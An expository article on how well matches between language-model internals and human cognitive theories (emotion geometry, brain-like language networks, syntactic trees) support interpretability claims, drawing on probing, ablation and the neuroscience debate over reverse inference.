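# Matching human cognitive theories as evidence in AI interpretability

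## What it means for a model's internals to match a psychological theory

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic collected the internal patterns that go with 171 emotion words in one of the company's Claude language models. They found that the patterns differ mainly in how pleasant and how intense the emotion is, which is roughly how psychologists have arranged human emotions for decades. What does that agreement show about the model?

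Interpretability is the branch of AI research that looks inside trained neural networks to explain what they do. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network predicts text well, and researchers have to work out afterwards what the network is doing. They often find something that psychology or neuroscience already has a name for, such as a grammatical tree or a map of space. A match is an agreement between a pattern in a model's internals and a claim or prediction of a theory of human cognition. The quantities in such a theory, such as arousal, belief and working memory, are called constructs. Scientists posit them and measure them indirectly, for instance through people's ratings.

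Researchers tend to cite a match as a reason to trust their interpretation of the network, and sometimes as a reason to think the network resembles humans. For example, *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) describes the same two dimensions of emotion in two families of language models and suggests that these models capture something fundamental about how humans represent emotion. Whether a match supports such conclusions depends on how the researchers obtained it.

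### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The activations change with the input, while the model's weights stay fixed after training.

A list of a thousand numbers is also a point in a thousand-dimensional space. Much of the field assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, that the concept is more strongly present the further an activation extends in that direction, and that concepts combine by addition. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this the linear representation hypothesis. They consider it well supported for some concepts, but false for some models if it is taken to cover all concepts. A simple way to find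 a candidate direction is to average the activations over texts that contain the concept and subtract the average over texts that don't.

Another way is to train a probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts a property from the activations. Researchers label a set of inputs by hand or by rule, record the activations, and fit the probe to the labels. A linear probe computes z·v + b, where z is the activation, v is a learned direction and b is a constant. It predicts that the property is present if the result is above zero.

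Suppose a layer has only three numbers per token, and a probe trained to detect anger has the direction v = (0.8, −0.6, 0) and the constant b = −0.5. A sentence about a man slamming a door produces the activation (2, 0.5, 1). The probe's score is 0.8×2 − 0.6×0.5 + 0×1 − 0.5 = 0.8, which is positive, so the probe classifies the sentence as "anger". A sentence about folding towels produces (0.5, 1, 1) and scores 0.4 − 0.6 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.7, so the probe classifies it as "no anger".

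### Interventions

A probe only reads a model's internals, while an intervention changes them to see what happens to the output. Three kinds of intervention recur in the cases below.

Steering adds a direction to the activations. Adding 2v, which is (1.6, −1.2, 0), to the towel sentence's activations gives (2.1, −0.2, 1) and raises the probe's score from −0.7 to 1.3. Because v has length 1, adding 2v always raises the score by 2, so this increase provides no information about the model. That comes from seeing whether the model writes angrier text after the remaining layers process the changed activations.

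Ablation removes a unit, a direction or a larger subspace from the computation. The door sentence's component along v is 1.3v, and subtracting it leaves (0.96, 1.28, 1). The probe now scores −0.5, as it would for any input ablated this way, because nothing is left along v. If the model's continuation is also no longer angry, the output depended on something in that direction.

Activation patching replaces an activation from one input with the activation from another. Sharkey and colleagues use the example of two prompts that ask for the capitals of France and Italy. A researcher runs the prompt about Italy, saves the activation at some point in the network, and inserts it at the same point while the model processes the prompt about France. If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that point carries information about which country the prompt asks about. The swap can't reveal information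 that the two prompts share, such as that the answer should be a city.

Interventions can understate or overstate what a component does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that when researchers ablate one part of a language model, later parts partly compensate, so a small effect may hide a real dependence. The paper illustrates the opposite error with zebra finches. Silencing a certain region of a finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. The sudden silencing had upset downstream circuits, so its immediate effect overstated the region's own role.

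### Presence, use and likeness

Someone who reports a psychological construct inside a model may be making claims of very different strength.

The presence claim is that information about the construct can be read from the model's internals. A probe that does well on inputs outside its training set is evidence for this claim. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, discuss a model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe on some layer predicts the refusals, we can conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer but not that the layer computes it, because an earlier layer may encode another concept that affects both the activations and the refusals.

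Finding a construct with a probe also does not show that the model uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) studied models trained on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The models encoded linguistic properties that the task did not require. In synthetic tests, probes recovered properties well above chance even when the researchers had scattered them through the data as random noise.

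The use claim is that the model relies on the information to produce its output. Evidence for this claim has to come from interventions, and different kinds of intervention support different conclusions. Steering shows that pushing the model's activations along a direction can change the output. Ablation and patching come closer to showing that the model's ordinary output depended on what was already there. Joshi and colleagues insist that even then, the result covers only the conditions tested and does not establish that researchers have found *the* mechanism. Hu and colleagues add that knowing that a component matters is much less informative than knowing what operation it performs.

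A more demanding test of use is whether the construct explains the model's mistakes. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) draws on the philosophy of cognitive science for three criteria of representation. The activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information for its task, and the activations must be capable of misrepresenting the property. Harding imagines a model that rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher who suggests that it has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. The researcher can test this by altering the activation so that it encodes a noun, which should remove the error.

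The likeness claim is the strongest. It says that the model's process is of the same kind as the human process the theory describes. Whether two processes are of the same kind depends on the level of analysis. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) recommends David Marr's three levels and illustrates them with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it follows a procedure, such as adding decimal digits from the right and carrying. At the implementation level, it has gears or circuits. Two registers can give the same sums while one works in decimal and the other in binary, so matching answers show only that they match at the computational level.

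A claim that a language model's internals match a psychological theory is usually about the algorithm, since nobody expects the model to share the brain's physical parts. Evidence for such a claim would include the same intermediate steps, or the same characteristic errors under the same conditions. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend studying edge cases and patterns of breakdown, where different algorithms behave differently. Overall similarity of behaviour is weak evidence. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which is about the use of language models in psychology, notes that even a very close correspondence leaves open whether a model engages the psychological process or reproduces associations it has learned. Sofroniew and colleagues report interventions as evidence that the model uses its emotion patterns, but they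 don't claim that these patterns work as human emotion does, and they warn that the mechanisms may differ a lot.

### Is an established theory independent support?

A match with an established psychological theory is arguably good evidence about a model's internals, because the theory leaves a researcher much less freedom in interpreting them. A researcher who starts from the activations and asks what a direction means can choose among many interpretations, and people are good at finding meaning. Researchers commonly infer a direction's meaning from the inputs that activate it most strongly, but according to Sharkey and colleagues, this method yields plausible stories even for arbitrary directions. In one experiment on BERT, an early language model, people gave dramatically different meanings to the same directions depending on which collection of text the examples came from. By contrast,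 the psychologist James Russell based his circular arrangement of emotions, published in 1980, on human data and not on a language model. If a language model's internals fall into the same arrangement, coincidence seems a poor explanation.

A test for a match can depend too heavily on the theory being tested, even when that theory is independent of the model. Researchers need labels, stimuli and a measure for the test, and they often take all three from the theory.

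A probe finds only concepts that somebody has already defined well enough to label, so probing a model that sorts its inputs into categories humans have not named will still give results in human terms. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) also identifies a risk of confirmation bias. Researchers have to scrutinise directions discovered without labels to work out what they mean, but they seldom question a direction that they trained a probe to find.

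The choice of stimuli creates another problem, which the same researchers demonstrated with an image-recognition network. They trained ordinary probes for 148 kinds of object, such as horses and buildings. For each kind, they then collected pictures in which the probe had wrongly detected the object, and trained a second probe to pick out those pictures. Although the second probes had no examples of the object to learn from, they detected it with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two probes' directions were also fairly similar. Much of what the ordinary probes had learned was therefore whatever tends to accompany the object. The same thing can happen with stories about fear and stories about contentment, which presumably differ in many ways besides the emotion.

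*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports that emotion directions form a circle like Russell's. The researchers asked the model to rate each emotion word for valence (pleasantness) and arousal, fitted two axes to those ratings, and projected the emotion directions onto the axes. That procedure makes a circle much less surprising. But the largest axis of variation, which was chosen without using the ratings, already tracked valence closely, so the circle is not wholly an artefact.

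Both arguments seem right but incomplete, and the disagreement depends on whether the analysis could easily have come out differently. A match supports an interpretation to the extent that it would have been unlikely if the interpretation were wrong. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the match if the interpretation is right with its probability if the interpretation is wrong. Neuroscientists have argued for years about the same comparison in debates over reverse inference, the step from observed brain activity to a mental process. The comparison requires specific rival explanations, and two of them matter in nearly every case.

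### Two rivals: the text and the untrained network

The common-source explanation holds that a model resembles human psychology because it learned the statistics of text written by humans. The clearest demonstration concerns the months, which language models arrange in a circle, as if they grasped the cycle of the year. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the circle from word counts alone. It studies word embedding models, simple systems that give each word one fixed list of numbers and learn only from which words occur near each other. Such a system in effect compresses a table whose entry for words i and j is roughly log(P_ij / (P_i P_j)), where P_ij is how often the two words occur together and P_i and P_j are how often each occurs. In real text, the entry for two months depends almost entirely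 on how many months lie between them. The main components of such a table are sine and cosine waves over the year, and plotting the largest pair against each other gives a circle. The circle survived even when the researchers deleted every sentence that mentions two months together, because so many other words vary with the seasons. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries and recovers the circle of fifths from the way chords occur together. These results don't count against the circle being present in a model, and the model may well use a circle it picked up from word counts. But if a table of word counts is enough to produce a pattern, the pattern is poor evidence that the model resembles human psychology. Sofroniew and colleagues expect that a simple embedding model would show much the same structure for emotions, so they treat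 their own match as a sanity check.

The untrained control tests whether the pattern depends on learning at all. Researchers run the same analysis on a network with random weights. Probing is supposed to reveal what a model learned in training, so an ideal probe should do badly on the random network, according to *Probing via Prompting* (2022). Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, report that real probes often do surprisingly well on it. Presumably random layers still preserve which words the input contained, and the probe learns the rest from its labels. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found a similar problem with a popular method that splits activations into many components, has a language model describe each one, and scores the description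 by how well it predicts where the component is active. In many settings the scores were similar for trained and randomised networks, even though the components differed. Those from randomised networks mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens and did not become more abstract in later layers. If a match disappears in the untrained network, it must depend at least partly on training. This doesn't rule out the common-source explanation, because a random network has not learned the statistics of any text. Testing that explanation requires a comparison with something like a word embedding model, which has learned those statistics and little else.

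## Reading mental processes from brain activity, and its use on language models

Neuroscientists were interpreting internal activity long before anyone looked inside a language model. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) gives a coarse measure of activity across the brain while a person does a task. Researchers then try to infer which mental processes the activity reflects, which is called reverse inference. In 2007, for example, a newspaper article about reactions to political candidates reported that people who disliked John Edwards felt disgust at pictures of him. It inferred the disgust from increased activity in the insula, which it described as an area associated with negative emotions. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack quotes the passage in his slides *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*.

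### Why the inference is not valid

Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, writes the argument out roughly as follows:

1. In this study, brain area Z was active during a certain task.
2. In other studies, area Z was active when mental process X was presumably at work.
3. Therefore, process X was at work during this task.

The second premise is that the activity occurs whenever the process does, but the conclusion follows only if the activity never occurs without the process. This mistake is called affirming the consequent. An example is concluding that it is raining because there are clouds, on the grounds that there are clouds whenever it rains.

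One of Poldrack's examples is an fMRI study of rats. The striatum, which earlier work had linked to reward, was more active while the rats suckled their pups than while they received cocaine. The researchers concluded that suckling was more rewarding than cocaine, but that would follow only if reward were the only thing that could activate the striatum.

The argument would be valid if a brain area were active exactly when a particular process was at work, but this is rarely true. *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies* (Poldrack and Yarkoni, 2016) lists studies that link the front of the insula to pain, awareness of the body's internal state, error monitoring, sustained attention and the processing of speech sounds. Activity there is therefore weak evidence that somebody feels disgust.

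An invalid argument can still make its conclusion more likely, as clouds are some evidence of rain. How much more likely depends on two quantities.

### The likelihood ratio and the prior

Let M be the hypothesis that the mental process was at work, and let A be the activity that the researchers observed. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of M after the scan:

P(M | A) = P(A | M) P(M) / [P(A | M) P(M) + P(A | not M) P(not M)]

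P(M) is the prior, which is how probable the process was before the scan, given the task. P(M | A) is the posterior. The formula for P(not M | A) has the same denominator, so dividing the first by the second cancels it and leaves:

P(M | A) / P(not M | A) = [P(A | M) / P(A | not M)] × [P(M) / P(not M)]

The posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. Odds of r to 1 correspond to a probability of r / (1 + r).

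The scan affects the result only through the likelihood ratio. If an area is active 80% of the time when people use working memory and 80% of the time when they don't, the ratio is 1 and the scan provides no information about working memory. An area is selective for a process if it is active much more often with the process than without it.

### The Broca's area calculation

Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, is one of the brain's best-known language areas. Poldrack asked how strongly activity there suggests that a person is processing language. He used BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. He centred a 20 mm wide cube on a point in the area and counted the comparisons that reported activity inside it.

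| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Cube active | 166 | 199 |
| Cube not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 |

The cube was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons, so P(A | M) is about 0.191. It was active in 199 of the 2,353 other comparisons, so P(A | not M) is about 0.085. Dividing the unrounded figures gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. If language processing had a 50% probability before the scan, the prior odds are 1 and the posterior odds are about 2.3, which is a probability of about 0.69.

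Activity in a well-known language area therefore raises the probability from 50% to 69%. By a convention that Poldrack cites, a ratio between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, between 3 and 10 is moderate, and above 10 is strong.

A prior of 50% may also be too high. Researchers tend to use reverse inference for processes that their task did not directly manipulate, and the prior for these is usually lower. If we instead use the share of language comparisons in the database (869 of 3,222, or 27%), the posterior is only 45%, so even after seeing the activity, the study is more likely to be about something other than language. The same figure can be read from the table, where 166 of the 365 comparisons that activated the cube were about language.

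The posterior would be much higher if the area were more selective. If only 20 of the other comparisons had activated the cube, the likelihood ratio would be about 22, and the posterior would be 96% with the even prior and 89% with the lower one. A stronger response to language would raise the posterior less. Even if every language comparison had activated the cube, the ratio would be only about 12, because so many other tasks activate it too.

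Selectivity also depends on how large an area the researcher considers. The ratio rose to 4.5 when Poldrack repeated the search with a 4 mm cube and fell to 1.7 with a 40 mm cube. One common definition of Broca's area has about the volume of a 28 mm cube, so an inference from the whole area is probably weaker than the worked example suggests.

These figures describe kinds of study rather than mental processes, which Poldrack considers the most important limitation of his analysis. BrainMap labelled a comparison as "language" or "memory" but did not record which mental processes people used. Somebody who silently repeats a list of words in a memory experiment is using language, but any resulting activity in the area would presumably make it look less selective for language in the table.

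### Base rates in large databases

In 2011, Yarkoni, Poldrack and others introduced Neurosynth, which automates this kind of calculation. It extracts the locations of brain activity from published papers, and the terms those papers use often. By 2016 it covered more than 10,000 studies. For any location, it can estimate how often papers report activity there, both among papers that use a term such as "pain" and among papers that don't. Poldrack and Yarkoni describe how another group applied it to the front of the insula. Nearly every kind of task activated the area, but activity there was most strongly associated with switching between tasks and holding back responses.

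A larger database doesn't remove the need for a prior. In 2015, Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger used Neurosynth to argue that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, an area that many tasks activate, is selective for pain. Yarkoni insists in *Still not selective* that nothing about Neurosynth supports their main conclusions. Part of the dispute, which Calzavarini and Cevolani review in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, concerned base rates. Pain appears in 3.5% of the studies and memory in 16%, but Neurosynth by default gives every term a prior of 50%.

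The choice of priors can reverse a conclusion. Suppose that activity in some area has a likelihood ratio of 5 for pain and 3 for memory. With priors of 50% for each, pain is more probable, at 83% against 75% for memory. With each topic's share of the papers in the database as its prior, memory is more probable, at 36% against 15% for pain. Neither pair of priors is obviously right, since the number of papers about pain is a poor guide to how often people in scanners feel it. Yarkoni also objected that Lieberman and Eisenberger had compared Z-scores, which measure the strength of the evidence for an association rather than the strength of the association itself.

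### Defences of reverse inference

Some neuroscientists concluded from Poldrack's paper that all reverse inferences are invalid. *When fixing problems kills personal development*, an fMRI study that relies on such inferences, calls this conclusion too pessimistic. Defenders of reverse inference have mostly tried to narrow the question to one that researchers can answer from brain activity.

Edouard Machery proposes comparing two named hypotheses and leaving the prior out. In Poldrack's calculation, "not M" covers everything else a brain might be doing, and the 8.5% is an average over very different studies. If the only serious alternative to language is a process that activates the cube in 2% of studies, the ratio is nearly 10. If the alternative activates the cube in 19% of studies, the ratio is 1 and the area can't help us decide. How informative the area is therefore depends on which hypotheses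 are compared. The weakness of this approach is that both hypotheses may be wrong. Yarkoni raised a similar objection to the pain claim, which rested largely on comparing pain with only three other groups of terms.

Florian Hutzler would restrict the inference to a known task. Poldrack and Yarkoni give the example of reading. If we know that a person is reading, a certain pattern of activity might well indicate that the brain is decoding letters, even though the same pattern might mean something else in a person who is listening to music. The conclusion then applies only to reading.

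A third approach infers mental processes from patterns of activity across many brain areas, since a pattern may be more selective for a particular process than any one area is. In a 2009 study, Poldrack and colleagues trained a classifier on some people's brain activity and used it to identify which of eight tasks other people were doing. It was right more than 80% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A later classifier identified which of 26 task comparisons brain activity came from with more than 50% accuracy. It often confused similar tasks from different studies, which suggests that it had picked up something about the mental processes those tasks share.

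Classifiers of this kind can only choose from a fixed list. According to *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition*, there was little evidence that they work at new research sites, with new experimental designs or on different groups of people. A brain decoder is in effect a probe, so its success supports only the claim that the decoded information is present in the brain activity.

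Calzavarini and Cevolani argue that much of the debate conflates two uses of reverse inference. Researchers may use it to justify a conclusion or to choose a hypothesis worth testing, and the second use requires much less evidence. They quote a 2011 paper in which Poldrack calls reverse inference a very useful strategy for generating new hypotheses. On that view, the insula finding would have been a reason to run another experiment on disgust, which seems right.

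### Forward inference

Henson (2006), in *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging*, offers an alternative that doesn't require knowing what any brain area is for. The researcher starts with two rival theories and looks for two conditions that differ in some mental process according to one theory but not according to the other. If the two conditions produce qualitatively different patterns of brain activity, that is evidence for the first theory. Henson calls this forward inference. (Other neuroscientists use the term more loosely, for predicting brain activity from a mental process.)

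His example is recognition memory. People study a list of words and later see those words mixed with new ones. For each word they recognise, they say whether they remember the moment they saw it or just know that it was there. Behavioural data alone had not settled whether these two answers reflect stronger and weaker versions of the same memory signal, as in single-process theories, or two kinds of memory, recollection and familiarity, as in dual-process theories.

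Henson and colleagues scanned people during such a test. A region in the posterior cingulate was more active for "remember" responses than for "know" responses, and a region in the right frontal lobe showed the reverse. A single signal that varied only in strength would not obviously produce both differences.

A reversal like this isn't enough, because one process could excite the first region and suppress the second. Henson therefore also requires both regions to change in the same direction relative to a baseline in at least one of the conditions. Both did, since each was more active for "remember" or for "know" than for new words. The inference still depends on the assumption that the same process doesn't use different regions in different conditions of the same experiment.

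The result seemed to favour dual-process theories, but a supporter of the single-process view could suggest that people who merely "know" a word might be less sure, and that the frontal region reflects the extra checking they do before they answer. Henson's group tested this by asking people how confident they were. The frontal region was most active for low-confidence answers, whether the person called the word old or new, so it seemed to track the difficulty of the decision rather than the strength of the memory. A single memory signal plus a checking process could explain both experiments. Henson concludes that forward inference always depends on which theories are being compared, though a new explanation counts only if it is specific enough to test.

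Matching a language model to a psychological theory should be much more like forward inference than reverse inference, because forward inference requires a rival theory that predicts a different result.

### A language network in language models

The exact position of the brain's language network varies between people, so neuroscientists don't find it by anatomy alone. They use a localizer, a short experiment that compares activity during two conditions, and select the brain areas that respond more to the condition of interest. For language, the two conditions are usually sentences and lists of made-up words.

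AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, ran this localizer on 18 language models. They gave each model 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve non-words, and recorded the activations at the output of every layer. They counted each number in a layer's output as a unit, so a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer has 131,072 units. They used a t-test to rank the units by how reliably they were more active for sentences than for non-word strings, and treated the top 1% or less as the model's language network.

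They then ablated the selected units in ten models and compared the damage with that from ablating the same number of random units. Before ablation, every model continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Most of the models shown still did so after losing a random 1% of their units, but they produced gibberish after losing the top 1% of language units. On three standard sets of language tests, removing only 0.125% of units had a large effect (0.8 standard deviations) if they were language units and a small one (0.1) if they were random.

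The selected units also behaved somewhat like the human language network on new material. They responded most strongly to sentences, less to scrambled words or sentences with made-up nouns and verbs, and much less to arithmetic and computer code. Small sets of these units predicted recordings from people's language areas better than small sets of random units did.

The results for other abilities were mixed. The researchers compared hard and easy arithmetic to find an equivalent of the multiple demand network, which the brain uses for many kinds of difficult tasks. For the theory of mind network, which people use to reason about other people's thoughts, they compared ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs or maps. Ablating the selected units produced the expected pattern of damage in only three of ten models for the multiple demand network and four of ten for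 the theory of mind network.

The localizer ranks units and selects the top 1%, so it always finds some, whether or not the model contains anything like the network in question. The localizer alone is therefore weak evidence, and the argument depends mostly on the ablations. For language, the ablations support the claim that these models rely on the selected units to process text, far more than on random units. But random units are a weak comparison. A more serious alternative explanation is that the selected units are needed to process any meaningful text, whatever its topic.

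The ablations can't distinguish that rival from a specialised language network. In people, damage confined to the language areas leaves arithmetic and general reasoning largely intact. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't find this separation in language models. A model without its language units can't process the question, so it fails at every task. Every task reaches the model as text, so we should expect this failure under either hypothesis, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

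The university's publicity was less careful. EPFL's *New preprint* (2025) announced that the researchers had found units mirroring all three brain networks. On another page, EPFL says the ablated models are very similar to stroke patients who have severe language problems but are otherwise intact. This claim of likeness depends on the models' other abilities also being intact. AlKhamissi, quoted on the same page, proposes a better test, which is whether a model that also accepts images can still identify objects after losing its language units.

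### Later tests

Two of the same researchers took part in a larger study of the localizers for reasoning and theory of mind, and its results counted against the method. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with up to 90 billion parameters. In addition to random units, they ablated the units that were least active during the task, a control the earlier study lacked.

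Removing the top units did not hurt performance significantly more than removing the control units. On a set of mathematics problems, removing the least active units hurt performance the most. On all three theory-of-mind tests, removing the units selected by the arithmetic localizer hurt performance more than removing those selected by the theory-of-mind localizer. We would expect the opposite if the theory-of-mind localizer had found a theory-of-mind network.

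Jamaa and colleagues suggest that broader sets of stimuli might help, since the arithmetic localizer covers only addition and subtraction. They also suggest looking inside the layers as well as at their outputs. Both suggestions are reasonable, but choosing units by their activity may have a deeper problem. A unit can respond to stories about false beliefs because it tracks something else in those stories, and it can be very active without having much influence on the model's answer.

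The localizer approach has worked better for grammar. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) report that different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models.

The most substantial evidence for brain-like specialisation comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), which selects units by their effect on the model's answers. The study used 46 tasks in four domains (language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning). Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron (here a unit inside a layer), the researchers multiplied the difference in its activation between the two problems by the sensitivity of the model's answer to that neuron. If a neuron's activation is 3 on one problem and 1 on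 the other, and the sensitivity is 0.2, the score is 0.4. This score approximates the effect of patching the neuron, so the researchers did not have to patch millions of neurons one at a time.

In six models with between 24 and 123 billion parameters, the top 0.1% of neurons overlapped by 12.9% on average for tasks in the same domain and by 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Patching those neurons with activations from the alternative problem lowered accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in different domains. Patching language neurons lowered accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks but by less than 0.5% on the remaining domains. The effect was smallest for social reasoning, at 7.9% within the domain and 2.0% outside it.

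This result shows the separation that the localizer study could not, even though every task here was still in text. This is probably because the paired problems share nearly everything except the feature that decides the answer. Choosing neurons this way leaves out most of those that a model needs to read any question. As with Hutzler's proposal, the inference is stronger because the task is fixed and there are few alternatives.

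The study also works as a forward inference. If language models had one general reasoning system, physical, social and formal problems should depend on largely the same neurons. If they have separate systems, as the brain seems to, the neurons should differ. The result clearly favours separate systems, and this conclusion doesn't depend on knowing what any particular neuron does. An algorithm that grouped the tasks only by how much their neurons overlapped came close to recovering the four domains.

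As in Henson's memory experiments, there is a third possible explanation. Tasks in the same domain share vocabulary, so a model might separate them by topic. Han and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, an early and much weaker model that represents the meanings of social and physical words but can't do the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, language separated from everything else, but the three kinds of reasoning did not separate from one another. They also report that similarity between the prompts doesn't fully account for the overlap. These are good controls, but tasks in a domain often have similar answers too, such as numbers for arithmetic and feelings for emotional stories, and this might also explain the separation.

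It is less clear that the division matches the brain's. Han and colleagues assigned tasks to domains based on what neuroscientists generally believe about each brain network, and they note that many of these tasks have never been tested on people in a scanner. People also tend to write about arithmetic and other people's feelings in different places, so the common-source explanation could account for some of the separation. Han and colleagues suggest using the overlaps in language models to predict which brain network a new task will engage, then scanning people to test the prediction. Such a prediction could fail, so its success would be much better evidence of a real match.

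## Grammar in language models: what probes find and what models use

Grammar was one of the first areas where researchers reported a detailed match between a theory of human language and a language model's internals. In 2019, two groups found that BERT seemed to contain the sentence trees linguists draw and to process language in roughly the order textbooks describe. Much of the debate about what probes can show grew out of attempts to check results like these.

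### The structural probe

A dependency tree connects every word in a sentence, except the main one, to the word it depends on. In "Dogs near Rex bark", "dogs" depends on "bark", "near" depends on "dogs", and "Rex" depends on "near". The distance between two words in the tree is the number of connections on the path between them. "Rex" and "bark" are next to each other in the sentence but three steps apart in the tree. "Bark" agrees with "dogs", which is one step away in the tree.

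If we know the distance between every pair of words, we can recover the tree by connecting the pairs at distance 1, as *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) proves. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, therefore looked for these distances in the activations. Their structural probe predicts the distance between words i and j as

d(i, j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

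Here h_i and h_j are the activations for the two words, and B is a matrix that the probe learns. The probe subtracts one activation from the other, multiplies the result by B, and adds up the squares of the resulting numbers. It needs B because activations carry a lot of information besides grammar. Hewitt and Manning used newspaper sentences with known trees and chose a single B, shared across all sentences, to minimize the average gap between the predicted and true distances.

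Suppose a model has only four numbers per word, and B keeps the first three and drops the fourth.

| Word | Activation | After multiplying by B |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | (1, 0, 0, 2) | (1, 0, 0) |
| near | (1, 1, 0, 7) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Rex | (1, 1, 1, 4) | (1, 1, 1) |
| bark | (0, 0, 0, 9) | (0, 0, 0) |

The activations for "Rex" and "bark" differ by (1, 1, 1, −5). The squares of these numbers add up to 28, which doesn't match the distance between the two words in the tree. After B drops the last number, the squares add up to 3, which is the correct distance. B also gives the correct distances for the other five pairs. Squared distances work here because each step in the tree moves along a new dimension, so the squares add up along the path.

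Hewitt and Manning scored the probe by connecting the words of each sentence so that the total predicted distance was as small as possible, then counting how many of the true connections this recovered. In the example, it recovers all three. Linking each word to the next would recover only two, because it would wrongly link "Rex" to "bark".

On real sentences, linking each word to the next recovers 48.9% of the connections, while the structural probe recovered 82.5% from the best layer of the larger version of BERT. The probe needed only 64 to 128 dimensions after the multiplication, although each activation has 1,024.

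Hewitt and Manning also ran a version of the untrained control on ELMo, an older language model. They kept its trained word vectors but randomized the layer that combines information from different words. The probe recovered 59.8% of the connections from this network and 77.0% from the trained one. The trees it found in the random network were mostly simple variations on linking each word to the next. This 17-point gap is a fairer measure of what training contributes than the gap between BERT and the random network, since BERT has a different design.

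This is good evidence for a presence claim. Hewitt's blog post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, cautions that a probe can only establish whether a model encodes something in a form that the probe can extract. The post gives four example sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The probe kept the subject and verb close together in all of them, even though it got other parts of the trees wrong.

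The distances also leave out much of what linguists mean by syntax, such as which of two connected words depends on the other and the type of connection between them, such as subject or object. Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe to predict each word's depth in the tree, which supplies the direction. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) proposes a "polar probe" to recover the type of connection as well, and *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) tests both kinds of probe.

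Researchers still use the structural probe on current models. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) scores 42 types of grammatical relation separately, and notes that such a score measures how easily a relation can be read from the activations. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) trains the probe on ordinary dependency trees, then uses the distances it predicts for different kinds of clause to test a theory from another school of linguistics. That theory holds that speakers build sentences in stages called phases. This seems a better design than looking for the same trees the probe was trained on, because the probe was not trained on the phase theory and its distances could easily contradict that theory.

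### The classical pipeline

Engineers once built some language software as a pipeline. One program labelled each word's part of speech, the next worked out the sentence's structure, and later ones identified who did what to whom and which expressions referred to the same thing. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reported that BERT's layers follow much the same order.

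They trained probes for eight tasks on the 24-layer version of BERT and used two measures to locate each task. For the first, they gave a probe access to the word vectors alone, then to the first layer as well, then to the first two, and so on. If Δ(ℓ) is the improvement in the score from adding layer ℓ, the task's "expected layer" is

Σ ℓ·Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

For example, if a task's score rises by 10 points at layer 1, 5 points at layer 4 and 5 points at layer 12, its expected layer is (1×10 + 4×5 + 12×5) / 20 = 4.5. The second measure used a single probe that had access to all the layers and learned how much weight to give each one. The task's "centre of gravity" is the average layer under those weights.

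On both measures, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Individual sentences often departed from this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on early layers classified Toronto as a place. The classification changed to an organisation, the sports team, only after the probes had identified Toronto as the one being "smoked". Tenney and colleagues warn that we cannot tell how the model uses a pattern just from finding it.

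*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) later found roughly the same order in a Dutch model and a multilingual one, but the information was more spread out across layers than the peaks suggest.

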